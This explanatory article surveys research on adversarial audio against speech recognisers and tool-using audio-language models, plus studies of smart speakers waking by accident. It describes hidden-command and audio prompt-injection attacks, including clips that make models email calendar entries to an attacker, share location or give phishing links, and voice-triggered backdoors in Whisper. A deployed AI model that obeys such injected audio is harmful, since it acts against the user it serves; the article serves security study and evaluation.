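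This is good evidence that garbling can survive being played across a room, at least when the phone faces the loudspeaker and the volume stays fixed. The recogniser got 78 per cent of the words wrong, but the attackers did not choose the errors, so the test does not show that they could control the transcript. The team describes the test as preliminary, with few speakers, devices and acoustic conditions.

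Garbling live speech is harder still, because an attacker has to play the interfering sound before knowing what the speaker will say next. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) report overcoming this problem by using a language model to predict the coming words in real time.

The room tests suggest that attacks that garble a recogniser's transcript can survive playback well. Attacks that control the transcript can too, but their success rate has varied widely, from 8.4 per cent or less in the 2023 office test to 82 per cent for the full command played to Sphinx and 95 per cent for the altered wake word alone. The 82 per cent result came from a test in a quiet room, at a distance of half a metre, with a sound fitted to the loudspeaker. An attacker working in an unfamiliar living room would have none of those advantages.

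### Why a sound that fools one recogniser may fail on another

An attacker typically makes adversarial audio by repeatedly adjusting a sound to bring a particular model's output closer to the target, so the finished sound is tailored to that model. Another model, with a different design or trained on different recordings, may map sounds to words slightly differently, in which case the same adjustments have little effect. Attacks that only garble the transcript should transfer more easily than those that produce a chosen phrase, because any mistake by the second model is enough.

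Speech recognisers also have more parts that can differ than image recognisers do. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which attacks developed on a copy of an image recogniser worked on the original more than 90 per cent of the time. When they tried a similar approach on Google's speech service, it worked for one command in four.

CommanderSong's altered songs controlled the open-source model that Yuan and colleagues made them for, but when Chen and colleagues tested them on commercial devices, they failed in all 80 plays. The songs sometimes woke Google's assistant or got part of a command across, but no device carried out a command. When Chen and colleagues made new sounds using only openly available models, 13 of 50 commands worked on the commercial targets. The number rose to 49 after they built an approximate copy of each company's recogniser from the output of its online transcription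 service. An attacker may therefore not need a company's model if the company sells access to a similar one.

Apple offered no such service, so the team tried sounds made for other assistants on Siri. Seven worked in January 2019, but none of them worked from July of that year. An attack on a commercial assistant can therefore stop working, and an update could also make a device vulnerable to a sound it used to ignore.

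Attackers can depend less on a particular model by exploiting feature extraction, an earlier stage that many recognisers carry out in similar ways. In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) used this similarity to attack 12 models, seven of them proprietary. The 2015 and 2016 attacks on Google's recogniser relied on the same principle. But the results sound like noise, which is more conspicuous than a slightly altered song.

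The feature-based method of Liao and colleagues transferred to other recognisers better than older ways of garbling recordings. They made their altered sounds using only a small version of Whisper, and these gave that version a word error rate of 75 per cent. The same files gave error rates of 53 per cent on a large version of Whisper, and 40 and 42 per cent on HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, two recognisers of a different design. Even on those, the method caused many more errors than the older ones, many of which had almost no effect. Liao and colleagues did not test commercial services, and their method was not meant to make a recogniser produce a chosen sentence.

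Differences between recognisers give some protection, but a developer who builds an assistant on an openly published model loses part of it, because an attacker can prepare the sound on the same model. The attacker then only has to make the sound work despite the room's acoustics.

### What listeners notice

Researchers often describe adversarial audio as unintelligible or imperceptible. These are different claims, because a person may not understand a sound but still find it odd enough to investigate.

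Listeners produced only one correct transcript in 377 for the 2016 attack on Sphinx, which was strong evidence that the altered speech was unintelligible to people. In a follow-up, Carlini and colleagues placed an altered phrase between two normal ones and asked people to transcribe the recording. Only 24 per cent tried to transcribe the altered phrase, which suggested that most did not take it for speech.

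Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, suspected that transcription was too demanding a test. They made new sounds by the same method and recruited 500 people for five experiments. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would give 50 per cent. When participants heard a clip and the same clip played backwards, they picked the one that contained speech 70.6 per cent of the time. With a single clip, they correctly labelled it as speech or not 62.2 per cent of the time. They chose the right next word for a familiar phrase in 67.6 per cent of trials and the right answer to a spoken sum in 64.6 per cent.

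These scores disprove the claim that people get nothing from the sounds, but the listeners fell far short of full understanding. The researchers also helped them by saying that a robot had hidden English messages in the clips, letting them replay the sounds and, in the next-word tests, using the 20 phrases that earlier participants had most easily identified as speech. Replays don't explain the result, because people who heard a clip only once still chose the right word 69.8 per cent of the time.

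Expectation can also make altered speech much easier to understand. Abdullah and colleagues withhold the wording of their demonstration clips because the audio becomes "immediately understandable" to anyone who knows it. Public demonstrations are therefore misleading if the presenter reveals the command before playing the sound. An owner who knows what attackers tend to ask for might also recognise more than an unprepared volunteer.

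Altered songs and sentences are harder to notice than noise. In the Devil's Whisper study, no listener could identify a command after hearing a song once, but the researchers had already discarded five of their ten songs because the alterations were easier to hear in them. Liao and colleagues asked ten volunteers to compare original and altered speech, and the volunteers judged 86 per cent of the pairs indistinguishable. When they heard the altered clips alone, they noticed no significant distortion in 92 per cent. They also transcribed the altered speech with a word error rate of only 5.47 per cent, so people could still understand speech that the recogniser transcribed wrongly. Protopopov attempted over-the-air control, but people could still hear his alterations as noise in the recording.

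Researchers had asked the listeners in these studies to pay attention, so somebody cooking with the radio on would probably miss more. But Lepori and Firestone point out that an owner doesn't have to understand a whole command to respond to it. Realising that a noise contained speech, or catching a single number, could be enough to make someone check the phone.

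## Tests on audio-language models that can use tools

An attack on a speech recogniser produces a false transcript. An audio-language model can also make tool calls, so an attacker who controls its output may gain some control over the email account, calendar or browser connected to it. Three studies tested this in 2026. The first put the attacker's sound in a recording that the user gave the model, the second played background noise through the air, and the third laid speech over the user's own.

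### From a transcript to an action

An audio-language model M responds to both a recording and a user's request c, whereas a speech recogniser's output depends only on the sound. The attacker must therefore make an altered recording x̂ for which M(x̂, c) produces a chosen behaviour B, without knowing c. A clip that makes the model send an email when the user asks for a summary is much less useful if it fails when the user asks for a translation. The altered recording must also stay close enough to the original that the user does not notice the change.

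The simplest attack mixes a spoken instruction into the recording, but the user may hear it, and some models do not follow spoken instructions. An attacker can instead alter the sound so that the model writes the attacker's text as part of its own answer. The model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so the model may then treat the attacker's text as something the user wanted and act on it.

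Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave the first demonstration in 2023, in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*. Their altered sounds made a model include instructions in its answer, which then influenced the rest of the conversation. Chen, Wang and colleagues know of no other earlier study of this kind. They note that the 2023 study covered only a few cases on two models and that people could hear the alterations.

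### Recordings that carry a command

Chen, Wang and colleagues, a different team from the one that made the Devil's Whisper songs, presented an attack called AudioHijack at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026. They tested 13 openly published models, including Qwen2-Audio, Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and Mistral's Voxtral-Mini. All are small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

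The attacker in these tests knew the target model's internals and could alter a recording. The researchers prepared each clip with one set of requests and tested it with 100 others, some typed and some spoken.

The researchers tried to cause six kinds of misbehaviour. Five did not involve tools: claiming to hear nothing, refusing the request, stating a falsehood, giving the user a phishing link and adopting a strange persona. They ran 13,000 trials of these five and had three other language models judge the answers. The average success rate ranged from 84 to 94 per cent, depending on the misbehaviour.

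One model, SpeechGPT, was much harder to control, with attack success rates of 15 to 42 per cent. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its small vocabulary of 1,000 audio tokens, which gives an attacker fewer ways to adjust what the model receives. Two other models of the same type have more than 16,300. If they are right, SpeechGPT's resistance comes from its coarse representation of sound rather than an ability to detect attacks.

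Only three of the 13 models could use tools: Ultravox, Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini. The researchers gave them functions for searching the web, downloading a file, listing calendar entries and sending email. They calculated the success rate for tool misuse as the product of three proportions:

success = P(calls a tool) × P(correct syntax, given a call) × P(right tool and details, given correct syntax)

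In the hardest test, the model had to list the user's calendar entries and then email them to the attacker. Voxtral-Mini scored about 0.59 (0.63 × 0.97 × 0.96). The first factor was the lowest because the model often asked the user for confirmation before sending the email. Phi-4-Multimodal scored 0.83 and Ultravox 0.95. The attacks triggered unwanted web searches in at least 91 per cent of trials on every model, and unwanted downloads in at least 78 per cent.

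Across the three models, the average attack success rate ranged from 79 per cent for the calendar test to 96 per cent for one version of the web search. Chen and colleagues report the same range for the whole study, so both ends of the widely repeated figure of "79 to 96 per cent" on 13 models come from tests on three of them.

Clips prepared for a single request often failed with other requests, succeeding 18 to 65 per cent of the time on Voxtral-Mini. To find out why, the researchers examined the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier part of the input contributes to the next token. The weights favoured the user's request over the altered sound in failed attacks, while more of the weight was on the sound in successful ones. This suggests that the recording and the request compete for influence within the model, and that its design does not guarantee that the request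 will have more influence.

The attack also weakened in long recordings. When the researchers altered 15 seconds of a one-minute clip, the smallest model replied that it heard nothing in 97 per cent of trials. When they altered 15 seconds of a ten-minute clip, the rate fell to 58 per cent. That reply was one of the simplest misbehaviours, and the researchers did not repeat the test with tool calls, which are probably harder to cause in a long recording because they have to be exact. In another test, tool misuse declined faster than the other misbehaviours when the researchers made the model's choice of words more random.

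It is uncertain whether a user would notice the altered clips, because Chen and colleagues did not test any listeners. They relied on signal measurements, including a standard estimate of speech quality on which the altered speech scored 3.16 out of a maximum of about 4.5. They also compared the altered clips with a processed version of each recording instead of the untouched original, which probably made the differences look smaller. The measurements show that this method distorts a recording less than two older methods did, but they are not enough to establish the claim in AI Nexus Daily's *Voice AI Systems Are Vulnerable to Hidden Audio Attacks* (2026), a copy of an IEEE Spectrum article, that human ears cannot detect the changes.

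### Three commercial agents

The researchers then tried the attack on three commercial voice agents, one hosted by Microsoft and two by Mistral. They had no access to the internals of these services, so they prepared clips using closely related models that both companies had published. They selected 50 successful trials for each misbehaviour and sent the same clips to the commercial agents.

| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft) | Voxtral-Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral-Small (Mistral) |
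|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing the user's request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Claiming to hear nothing | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Stating a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Adopting a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Giving a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Misusing a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

These rates overstate how often a newly made clip would succeed, because the researchers used only sounds that had already worked on a related model. Each rate is also based on about 50 trials, so the true rate could be about 14 percentage points higher or lower, and the difference between 58 and 65 per cent may be due to chance.

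The attackers prepared the sounds they used against Voxtral-Small on a smaller related model, which has the same audio component but a different language model. The sounds still caused tool misuse in 41 per cent of attempts, although the phishing link, which has to be exact to the last character, usually failed. An attacker may therefore need only a published model that shares the target's audio component. Chen and colleagues report that attacks still transfer poorly between unrelated families of models, so their results do not establish that the same clips would work on assistants from Google, OpenAI or Amazon.

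In all these tests, the researchers sent sound as files through developers' programming interfaces. They did not test a home speaker or a phone. That limitation matters less for this attack than for a command hidden in a song, because people already give assistants recordings as files. Chen and colleagues mention self-hosted agents such as OpenClaw, which can fetch audio from messages and web pages automatically, so the owner does not need to open the recording.

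The team reported the weakness to Mistral and Microsoft. When IEEE Spectrum asked both companies for comment in May 2026, Mistral did not respond and Microsoft sent a statement. Futurism commented in *The Quiet Place* that the statement should make people hesitate before connecting important information to one of Microsoft's voice models.

### Background noise as a request

An always-listening assistant also picks up sound that nobody has given it to analyse. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026) tested whether noise alone could pass for a user's request. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and the University of Maryland, attacked one model, Qwen2-Audio, with full knowledge of its internals.

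One test used noises designed to make the model output one of three texts: a wake phrase, a request to delete calendar events or a request to send money. The noises came in two lengths and two levels of loudness, and each combination was tested ten times. When given the noises as audio files, the model produced exactly the intended text every time.

The researchers then played the noise through a laptop's loudspeaker, recorded it on an iPhone 15 and gave the recording to the model. Noise prepared without accounting for playback never worked. With the best preparation, the model produced the target text in all ten runs. It did so for the wake phrase even after the researchers told it to ignore background noise. But a small change to the recording's sampling rate stopped the attack.

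This is evidence that the attack works over the air, but it is weaker than the 100 per cent success rate suggests. The ten runs differed in the random choices the model made when generating its answer, not in the room, the phone or the distance between the laptop and the phone, which the paper does not give. Varying the room might well lower the rate, as it did for several of the attacks on speech recognisers.

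It is also unclear whether the attack would have made an assistant act. Sadasivan and colleagues counted a trial as successful if the model's written output contained the target text. The model had no tools, so it could not delete or send anything. If a model writes out a request to send money, it has only repeated the request. A voice agent would still have to interpret that text as an instruction and make a tool call. The researchers acknowledge that they also left out the separate wake-word detector and any password check that a real assistant might have.

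A second experiment tested whether noise played alongside a person's speech could make the model misunderstand it. When the audio was fed in as files, the louder of two noises produced transcripts with a word error rate of 55 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for random noise of similar loudness. The effect, which garbled the speech but did not give control of the model, persisted in a smaller test with audio played through the air.

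### Speech laid over the user's own

In the third study, *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the model's internals but attacked while the owner was already talking to the assistant. The owner had already said the wake word and got past the detector, so the attacker did not need to. But the attacker's speech had to compete with the owner's, and the model had to choose which to follow.

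The researchers wrote 200 pairs of instructions, each with a harmless request and a malicious one, in areas such as home control, finance and navigation. They turned both into synthetic speech, disguised the malicious one in ten ways and laid it over the harmless one. Some disguises imitated ultrasonic commands, some distorted the speech until it resembled noise, and others left a voice that people could hear but might not understand, such as one speaking a foreign language.

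Liu and colleagues tested 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio and a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, in a simulated environment with more than 50 tools. They recorded which tools each model called and used another language model, Qwen-Max, to help judge whether the calls matched the harmless or the malicious request. They warn that such a judge can be biased, and that a tool call in their simulation does not prove that a real product would carry out the same action.

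On average, the models followed the injected command in 49 per cent of trials, but the rate varied widely by type of disguise. The most successful disguise, which imitated an ultrasonic command, worked in 82 per cent of trials, while two of the distorted forms worked in fewer than 8 per cent.

The attacks also disrupted the user's own request. The models completed 76 per cent of the harmless tasks without an attack and 25 per cent with one, and the rate fell further as the attacker's speech covered more of the user's. A user who asks for the weather and does not get it may suspect something is wrong, even without hearing the attack. But failed requests are common with voice assistants, and the assistant may already have sent the money or message.

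### Does better hearing raise the risk?

Gemini 3 Pro followed the injected command in 69.1 per cent of trials, more than any other model tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a much weaker model, followed it least often, at 26.95 per cent. Liu and colleagues call this a "capability paradox", in which stronger models may be more sensitive to malicious speech. They also acknowledge that a weak model may appear safe only because it fails at most things.

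| Model | Harmless tasks completed, no attack | Injected commands followed | Harmless tasks completed under attack | Injected commands followed ÷ harmless tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 93.5% | 45.1% | 34.6% | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 93.0% | 69.1% | 41.0% | 0.74 |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 87.5% | 53.1% | 20.2% | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 83.0% | 49.6% | 29.3% | 0.60 |
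| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 59.7% | 36.8% | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 82.0% | 55.6% | 26.3% | 0.68 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 79.5% | 56.4% | 26.4% | 0.71 |
| MiMo-Audio | 66.5% | 44.3% | 12.7% | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5% | 50.5% | 23.2% | 0.77 |
| MiniCPM-o | 61.5% | 32.9% | 16.9% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42.0% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 0.64 |

The last column, calculated here from the published rates, roughly corrects for differences in the models' general ability by dividing each model's success rate on malicious tasks by its success rate on harmless ones. Flash-Lite completed only 42 per cent of harmless tasks when it was not under attack, so it was unlikely to be able to complete most malicious ones. The corrected figures are 0.64 for Flash-Lite and 0.74 for Gemini 3 Pro, a much smaller gap than the one between their uncorrected rates of 27 and 69 per cent. The correction is imperfect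 because the harmless and malicious tasks may not have been equally difficult.

Under attack, Flash-Lite followed the attacker in 27 per cent of trials and completed the user's task in 10 per cent, so it did neither in at least 63 per cent. For Gemini 3 Pro, the two rates add up to 110 per cent, so it did both in at least 10 per cent of trials. A user might find this harder to detect than a plain failure, because the assistant gives the expected answer while also taking an action that nobody in the room requested.

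Across all 11 models, those that completed a larger share of harmless tasks when not under attack also tended to follow a larger share of injected commands. The correlation is about 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. However, this apparent support for the paradox depends on the four weakest models. Among the other seven, which all completed at least 79 per cent of the harmless tasks, the correlation is 0.03, practically zero. Qwen3-Omni-Flash and Gemini 3 Pro were almost equally good at harmless tasks, yet Gemini followed about 50 per cent more injected commands. Seven models are too few to rule out a relationship, but general ability clearly does not determine how exposed a model is.

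The ability to make out distorted speech may explain more. With the most successful disguise, Gemini 3 Pro followed 92 per cent of injected commands and Qwen3-Omni-Flash followed 81.5 per cent. When the attacker's speech was unusually fast, the rates were 78.5 and 30.5 per cent. For one heavily scrambled form, they were 66 and 26.5 per cent, and Flash-Lite followed only 4 per cent. All three models followed most of the injected commands in the easiest condition, but their rates differed widely when the speech was harder to decode.

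Better speech recognition therefore probably does raise the risk, but only in the sense that a model cannot follow a command it cannot make out. A low attack success rate in this experiment is not evidence that a model recognised the second voice as somebody else's. To separate failing to make out a command from not following it, researchers could ask each model to transcribe the injected speech and count how often it followed the commands it transcribed correctly. A model that transcribed most of the commands but followed few would have some real protection.

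These results may not apply to newer models. The newest Google model in the three studies is Gemini 3 Pro, and the only OpenAI model is GPT-4o. Improving a model's hearing without teaching it whose instructions to follow would probably make it more vulnerable, but the studies do not show whether developers have done this with models released since. Gemini and Qwen differed in vulnerability at the same level of general ability, which suggests that a more capable model is not necessarily more vulnerable.

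### Which inaudible commands passed through a microphone

In their main comparison of 11 models, Liu and colleagues appear to have fed the mixed sounds to the models as files. A file doesn't pass through a microphone, where distortion would turn the ultrasound into speech. For a model to follow the command, the file must therefore already have contained recoverable speech, presumably produced by some form of simulation. The 82 per cent success rate for this disguise is best read as the share of commands a model follows once a microphone has turned the ultrasound into speech. It is weak evidence of how often a microphone would do that.

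The team ran separate tests with real loudspeakers and microphones. Average success across all ten disguises was 69 per cent at half a metre with the source pointed straight at the device. It fell to 28 per cent when the sound came from a right angle. Inaudible commands weakened more with distance than ordinary speech in a foreign language did. In a small test on three further models at 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres, the foreign-language attack worked in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and distance. Each combination had only one recorded outcome, so the test shows that the attack can work at 5 metres but not how reliably.

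The clearest evidence from a real device is a test of a commercial phone with ByteDance's Doubao assistant, which can operate other apps. Twenty volunteers spoke to it while researchers played malicious commands, including inaudible ones from an ultrasonic loudspeaker. The phone carried out about 60 per cent of the inaudible commands. This is the figure to use for inaudible commands that reach an assistant with tools through a real microphone, but it comes from one team's tests of one phone.

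Each volunteer took part in ten trials of each of the three kinds of attack, without knowing when a command would come or what form it would take. They rarely noticed the inaudible commands. The distorted speech was more effective, but they often heard that something was wrong. When the attack was in an unfamiliar dialect or language, they tended to notice a voice without understanding it. People might ignore such a voice in a busy street or café, but it would be much stranger at home.

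The volunteers were all from the researchers' laboratory and aged between 20 and 40. Children, who might have heard more, did not take part. But unlike most of the earlier ultrasound experiments, the test included a person using the phone during the attack.

In one demonstration, the user asked Doubao about the weather and a travel route. A hidden command made the phone start sharing its location through a map app and text the link to the attacker. One injected request can therefore trigger several actions in different apps that the owner would ordinarily have to start by hand. The paper describes the office as noisy in one passage and quiet in another, so the exact test conditions are unclear. Liu and colleagues reported their findings to the Doubao and Qwen teams but do not claim that either has confirmed or fixed the problem.

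### Tampered speech models

All the attacks so far change the sound that reaches a normal model. An attacker could also tamper with the model before a developer builds it into an assistant, adding a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the model's behaviour when a particular trigger occurs. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) used one person's ordinary voice as the trigger. Their altered version of the Whisper speech recogniser added a request for a bank transfer to 93 per cent of transcripts of that person's speech and about 2 per cent of transcripts of other people's. When the researchers passed successfully altered transcripts to four language-model agents in a simulated bank, the agents made the transfer in 48 to 82 per cent of cases. The false request reached each agent as part of the user's own message, with nothing in the text to show that it came from somebody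 else. In *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026) used everyday sounds such as a siren or a barking dog as triggers. Their backdoor makes systems built on the model perform worse, but does not let the attacker choose an action. Both methods face a serious obstacle because a developer must adopt the tampered model, but many developers build on models that other people have published. Once a developer has adopted the model, the attack on a chosen speaker needs no special sound, so a better microphone or an attentive owner would not stop it.

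## Measurements of accidental activation

In 2019 and 2020, two research groups played recorded speech to smart speakers for days and counted how often the speakers activated by accident. The groups measured very different rates, and the best-known number from their work is a maximum that is easy to mistake for an average.

### 134 hours of television

Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played 134 hours of Netflix series to seven smart speakers. They chose television because it has many voices, can be replayed identically and comes with captions that show which words activated a device. The 12 series, including *The West Wing*, *Narcos* and *The Big Bang Theory*, contain just over a million words.

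The speakers were a Google Home Mini, an Apple HomePod, a Harman Kardon Invoke running Microsoft's Cortana, and four Amazon Echo Dots from two generations. The Echo Dots could be set to respond to "Alexa", "Amazon", "Echo" or "Computer", and the researchers tested all four wake words on each generation. With the other three speakers, that made 11 combinations of speaker and wake word. One set of speakers stood in a soundproofed cabinet in the US and another in the UK, where the Invoke was not on sale. The researchers played all the audio twice to each set.

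A camera filmed the lights that come on when a speaker activates. The researchers did not count an activation as false if the captions within 20 seconds of it contained the wake word. They also compared the camera's record with Amazon's and Google's customer logs, and the two matched for at least 96 per cent of false activations. This means that false activations of those companies' speakers nearly always sent audio out of the room.

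The highest rate in the paper is 0.95 false wakes an hour, or 1.43 per 10,000 words, for a second-generation Echo Dot set to wake to "Echo" during *Riverdale* in the US. The published rates imply that this speaker woke falsely about ten times in ten and a half hours of the series. The team's web page attributes the 0.95 to the Google Home Mini during *The West Wing*, but according to the paper that speaker never exceeded 0.60 on any series.

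Over all 12 series, the Invoke had 54 false wakes, that same Echo Dot had 53 and the HomePod had 51. Dubois and colleagues report these as rates of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.38 false wakes an hour, or roughly one for every two and a half hours of television. The other eight combinations had fewer.

Even these averages are probably too high. The researchers counted a false wake if it occurred in either of the two US rounds, but the hourly rates match the counts divided by the length of one round. If each of the Invoke's 54 false wakes occurred in only one round, it woke 54 times in 268 hours, or 0.20 times an hour. If each occurred in both rounds, the rate was 0.40, so the actual rate is between 0.20 and 0.40.

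Newspapers reported in February 2020 that smart speakers could accidentally record people up to 19 times a day. That figure came from preliminary results, which the researchers replaced in July after improving their analysis.

On every speaker, at least half of the false wakes ended within about four seconds. The longest tenth lasted at least 10 seconds on the HomePod, 9 on the Home Mini and 8 on the Echo Dot that responded to "Echo", which is long enough for a complete spoken request.

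False wakes were also hard to reproduce. When the researchers replayed the relevant passages, ten more times for most speakers, most false wakes occurred in fewer than a quarter of all the runs. About a fifth of the Home Mini's false wakes occurred in more than three quarters of the runs. A sound that scores close to the detector's threshold could wake a speaker only some of the time, since a little random noise in the loudspeaker or microphone would decide whether it passed. On the Echo Dots, unlike the other speakers, a noticeable share of the false wakes that had been common in November 2019 had become rare by February 2020. Dubois and colleagues suspect that Amazon was adapting its detection to what the devices heard.

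Most speakers had more false wakes in the US than in the UK, and no speaker had more than five in common between the two countries. The rooms and the devices' regional settings both differed, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

### False wakes confirmed by replay

Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, tested 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers. Seven responded to English wake words, three to Chinese and one to German. The researchers placed the devices about a metre from a loudspeaker in a soundproof chamber and taped a light sensor over each one's indicator light.

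The English material consisted of 13 samples of about 24 hours each: five television series, four news programmes and four speech-recognition datasets. The team played each sample twice. Whenever an indicator lit up, a computer recorded the time and later replayed the ten seconds around it ten times. Two reviewers then independently checked a video of the event and discarded the event if someone had said the wake word or a closely related word, such as "Alexander" for "Alexa".

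The seven English-language speakers had 520 confirmed false wakes in total. The table shows their hourly rates, calculated here from the published counts, alongside those from the earlier study.

| Speaker and wake word | Dubois and colleagues, all series | Dubois and colleagues, worst series | Schönherr and colleagues, all material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoke, "Cortana" | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Echo Dot, second generation, "Echo" | 0.40 | 0.95 | not tested |
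| HomePod, "Hey Siri" | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Home Mini, "OK Google" or "Hey Google" | 0.38 or less | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Echo Dot, third generation, "Computer" | 0.38 or less | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Echo Dot, third generation, "Echo" | 0.38 or less | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Echo Dot, third generation, "Amazon" | 0.38 or less | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Echo Dot, third generation, "Alexa" | 0.38 or less | 0.18 | 0.32 |

Cortana did badly in both studies, but their other results mostly differ. The HomePod was among the three worst speakers in the first study and the best in the second, where its rate of false wakes was about 13 times lower. "Alexa" caused fewer false wakes than Amazon's other wake words in the first study but more than any of them in the second.

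Some of the disagreement probably comes from how the studies counted false wakes. Schönherr and colleagues confirmed each one by replaying it, which would remove many that happened only once, whereas Dubois and colleagues kept those. This may also be why about three quarters of the false wakes on Amazon's and Google's speakers in the second study recurred in at least four of the ten replays. Apple may also have improved its detector between the two tests. The measurements are not good enough to rank the brands, but they do show that speakers of that period woke by mistake between once every hour or two and once every day or two of continuous speech.

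### Sounds that wake an assistant

Many false wakes come from phrases that sound like the wake word. Schönherr and colleagues found that "a lesson" woke Alexa, "commuter" woke a speaker listening for "Computer", and "a city" woke Siri. Amazon's developer page *Implement AVS Infrastructure* lists "election" among the words that might wake Alexa.

Other false wakes are harder to explain. Dubois and colleagues reviewed those that had recurred at least three times and often found no clear resemblance to the wake word. When they read the captions aloud, they frequently could not wake the speaker again, so the actor's voice or the background music must have contributed. Unclear speech seemed to raise the risk. *Narcos* caused the most false wakes per word, many of them during Spanish dialogue. Sounds other than speech rarely caused false wakes. In Schönherr and colleagues' test, about six hours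 of recorded noise woke no devices, although a ringing phone and a car horn in television series each woke an Amazon speaker.

A wake word can also cause more false wakes in one language than in another. The German phrase *am Sonntag* ("on Sunday"), which is common in weather forecasts, resembles "Amazon". The Mandarin word *dàgē* ("big brother") often woke a speaker listening for "Echo". When the researchers played the same episodes of *Modern Family* in English and in German, with the speakers set to the language being played, "Computer" caused nine false wakes in English and one in German.

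To search more systematically, the researchers had synthetic voices read 50,000 English words and found 826 cases in which a word woke a speaker. They then tested whether a word's pronunciation could predict these activations, by counting the speech sounds someone would have to change, add or remove to turn it into the wake word. Of the 100 words closest to "Computer", 32 woke the speaker. Two-word wake phrases generally had fewer accidental triggers, and the researchers recommend them, but more words triggered "Hey Cortana" than triggered the much shorter "Echo". How different a wake word sounds from common words seems to matter more than its length.

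*LeakyPick* (2020) reports a similar search on a single device, an Echo Dot, which reliably reacted to 89 words other than its wake word. The paper classes 52 of them as phonetically distant from "Alexa", but its measure is crude because it compares simplified spellings that leave out most vowels. In 2021, researchers studying what they called the FakeWake phenomenon built a program that generated 965 false wake words for eight popular English and Chinese smart speakers.

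These lists show that confusable words exist, but a person who says one is less likely to wake a device than the lists suggest. Siegert (2021), in *Effects of Prosodic Variations on Accidental Triggers of a commercial Voice Assistant*, asked volunteers to record at home 89 words and phrases that had woken Amazon speakers when spoken by a synthetic voice. Only 150 of the 5,251 usable recordings, or 2.9 per cent, woke an Echo Dot. Of the 76 volunteers, 22 never woke it, while others did so up to eight times.

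Siegert found no sign that speaking speed, recording quality, sex or native language explained why some people woke the device more often than others, but intonation might. The pitch of people who never woke the device had a spread of about 70 hertz, compared with 120 for those who woke it once or twice and 100 for those who woke it more often, so the spread did not rise steadily with the number of activations. The volunteers also recorded isolated phrases, which people pronounce differently in running speech.

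Computer-generated words that sound like wake words could still activate voice assistants in late 2023. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) reports that the most successful ones woke Alexa, Google's assistant and Siri on every try, and Samsung's Bixby on 70 per cent of tries. These sounded so similar to the real wake words that a person might have confused them too.

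### What the second check catches

A false wake can lead to an action only if it passes every later check. Amazon introduced a cloud-based check in 2017, and Schönherr and colleagues found that Apple, Google and Microsoft had one as well.

The researchers used the speakers' lights to estimate how well these checks worked. A rejected activation normally ended within one or two seconds, so they treated a longer activation or a spoken reply as a sign that the cloud had accepted the false wake. About half of the false wakes passed, depending on the wake word. Microsoft's check was much stricter and passed only 8 of 197. Cortana's speaker lit up by mistake about twice as often as Alexa's but probably had far fewer false wakes that could have led to an action.

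A second check that stops half of all false wakes is much weaker than the one in the first section's hypothetical household, which stops 90 per cent. It also can't fully protect privacy, because the smart speaker has already sent at least a second or two of sound by the time the cloud rejects the wake.

The detector's threshold can also vary. On a first-generation Echo whose software the researchers reverse-engineered, a sound needed a score of 0.57 out of 1 to wake the device, but only 0.43 while the device was playing music or in a call. Amazon presumably lowered the threshold so that people could make themselves heard over the music, though a lower threshold also causes more false wakes. Google has let users adjust the sensitivity since April 2020, but neither study measured the effect.

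### Blocking broadcasts

Amazon uses acoustic fingerprints to stop its speakers from responding when someone says "Alexa" in an advertisement. A fingerprint is a compact description of a stretch of sound that a device or data centre can compare with incoming audio. The Echo that Schönherr and colleagues examined stored 50 fingerprints and received about 40 new ones a week, mostly of current advertisements for Amazon's own products. Amazon's data centres hold a larger collection.

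When Amazon does not know about a broadcast in advance, its data centres fingerprint the audio on the spot. *Alexa Super Bowl Ad* quotes Amazon's explanation that an algorithm looks for matching sound from many devices that wake at the same moment and then stops further devices from responding. Fortune (2018) reports the company's estimate that this prevents 80 to 90 per cent of devices from reacting.

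Amazon did not publish a test behind that estimate. If it is accurate, a talk-show joke that reached a million Alexa speakers would still trigger a response from 100,000 to 200,000 of them. The method also depends on many homes hearing the same thing at once, so it would probably help less with a series that people stream at different times, and it would not help with a sound that reaches only one home. Schönherr and colleagues also saw the Echo wrongly report matches for advertisements that were not on its list.

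### Learning from the owner's reactions

The newest measurement concerns a system that adapts to the individual user. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026) describes this experimental Samsung system, which runs after the speech recogniser. If a user says "stop" or ignores the reply, the system treats the activation as a probable false wake and stores a general description of the conditions, such as the type of background noise. If the user repeats a request that the system blocked, it treats the block as a mistake. It uses the stored descriptions to judge later activations.

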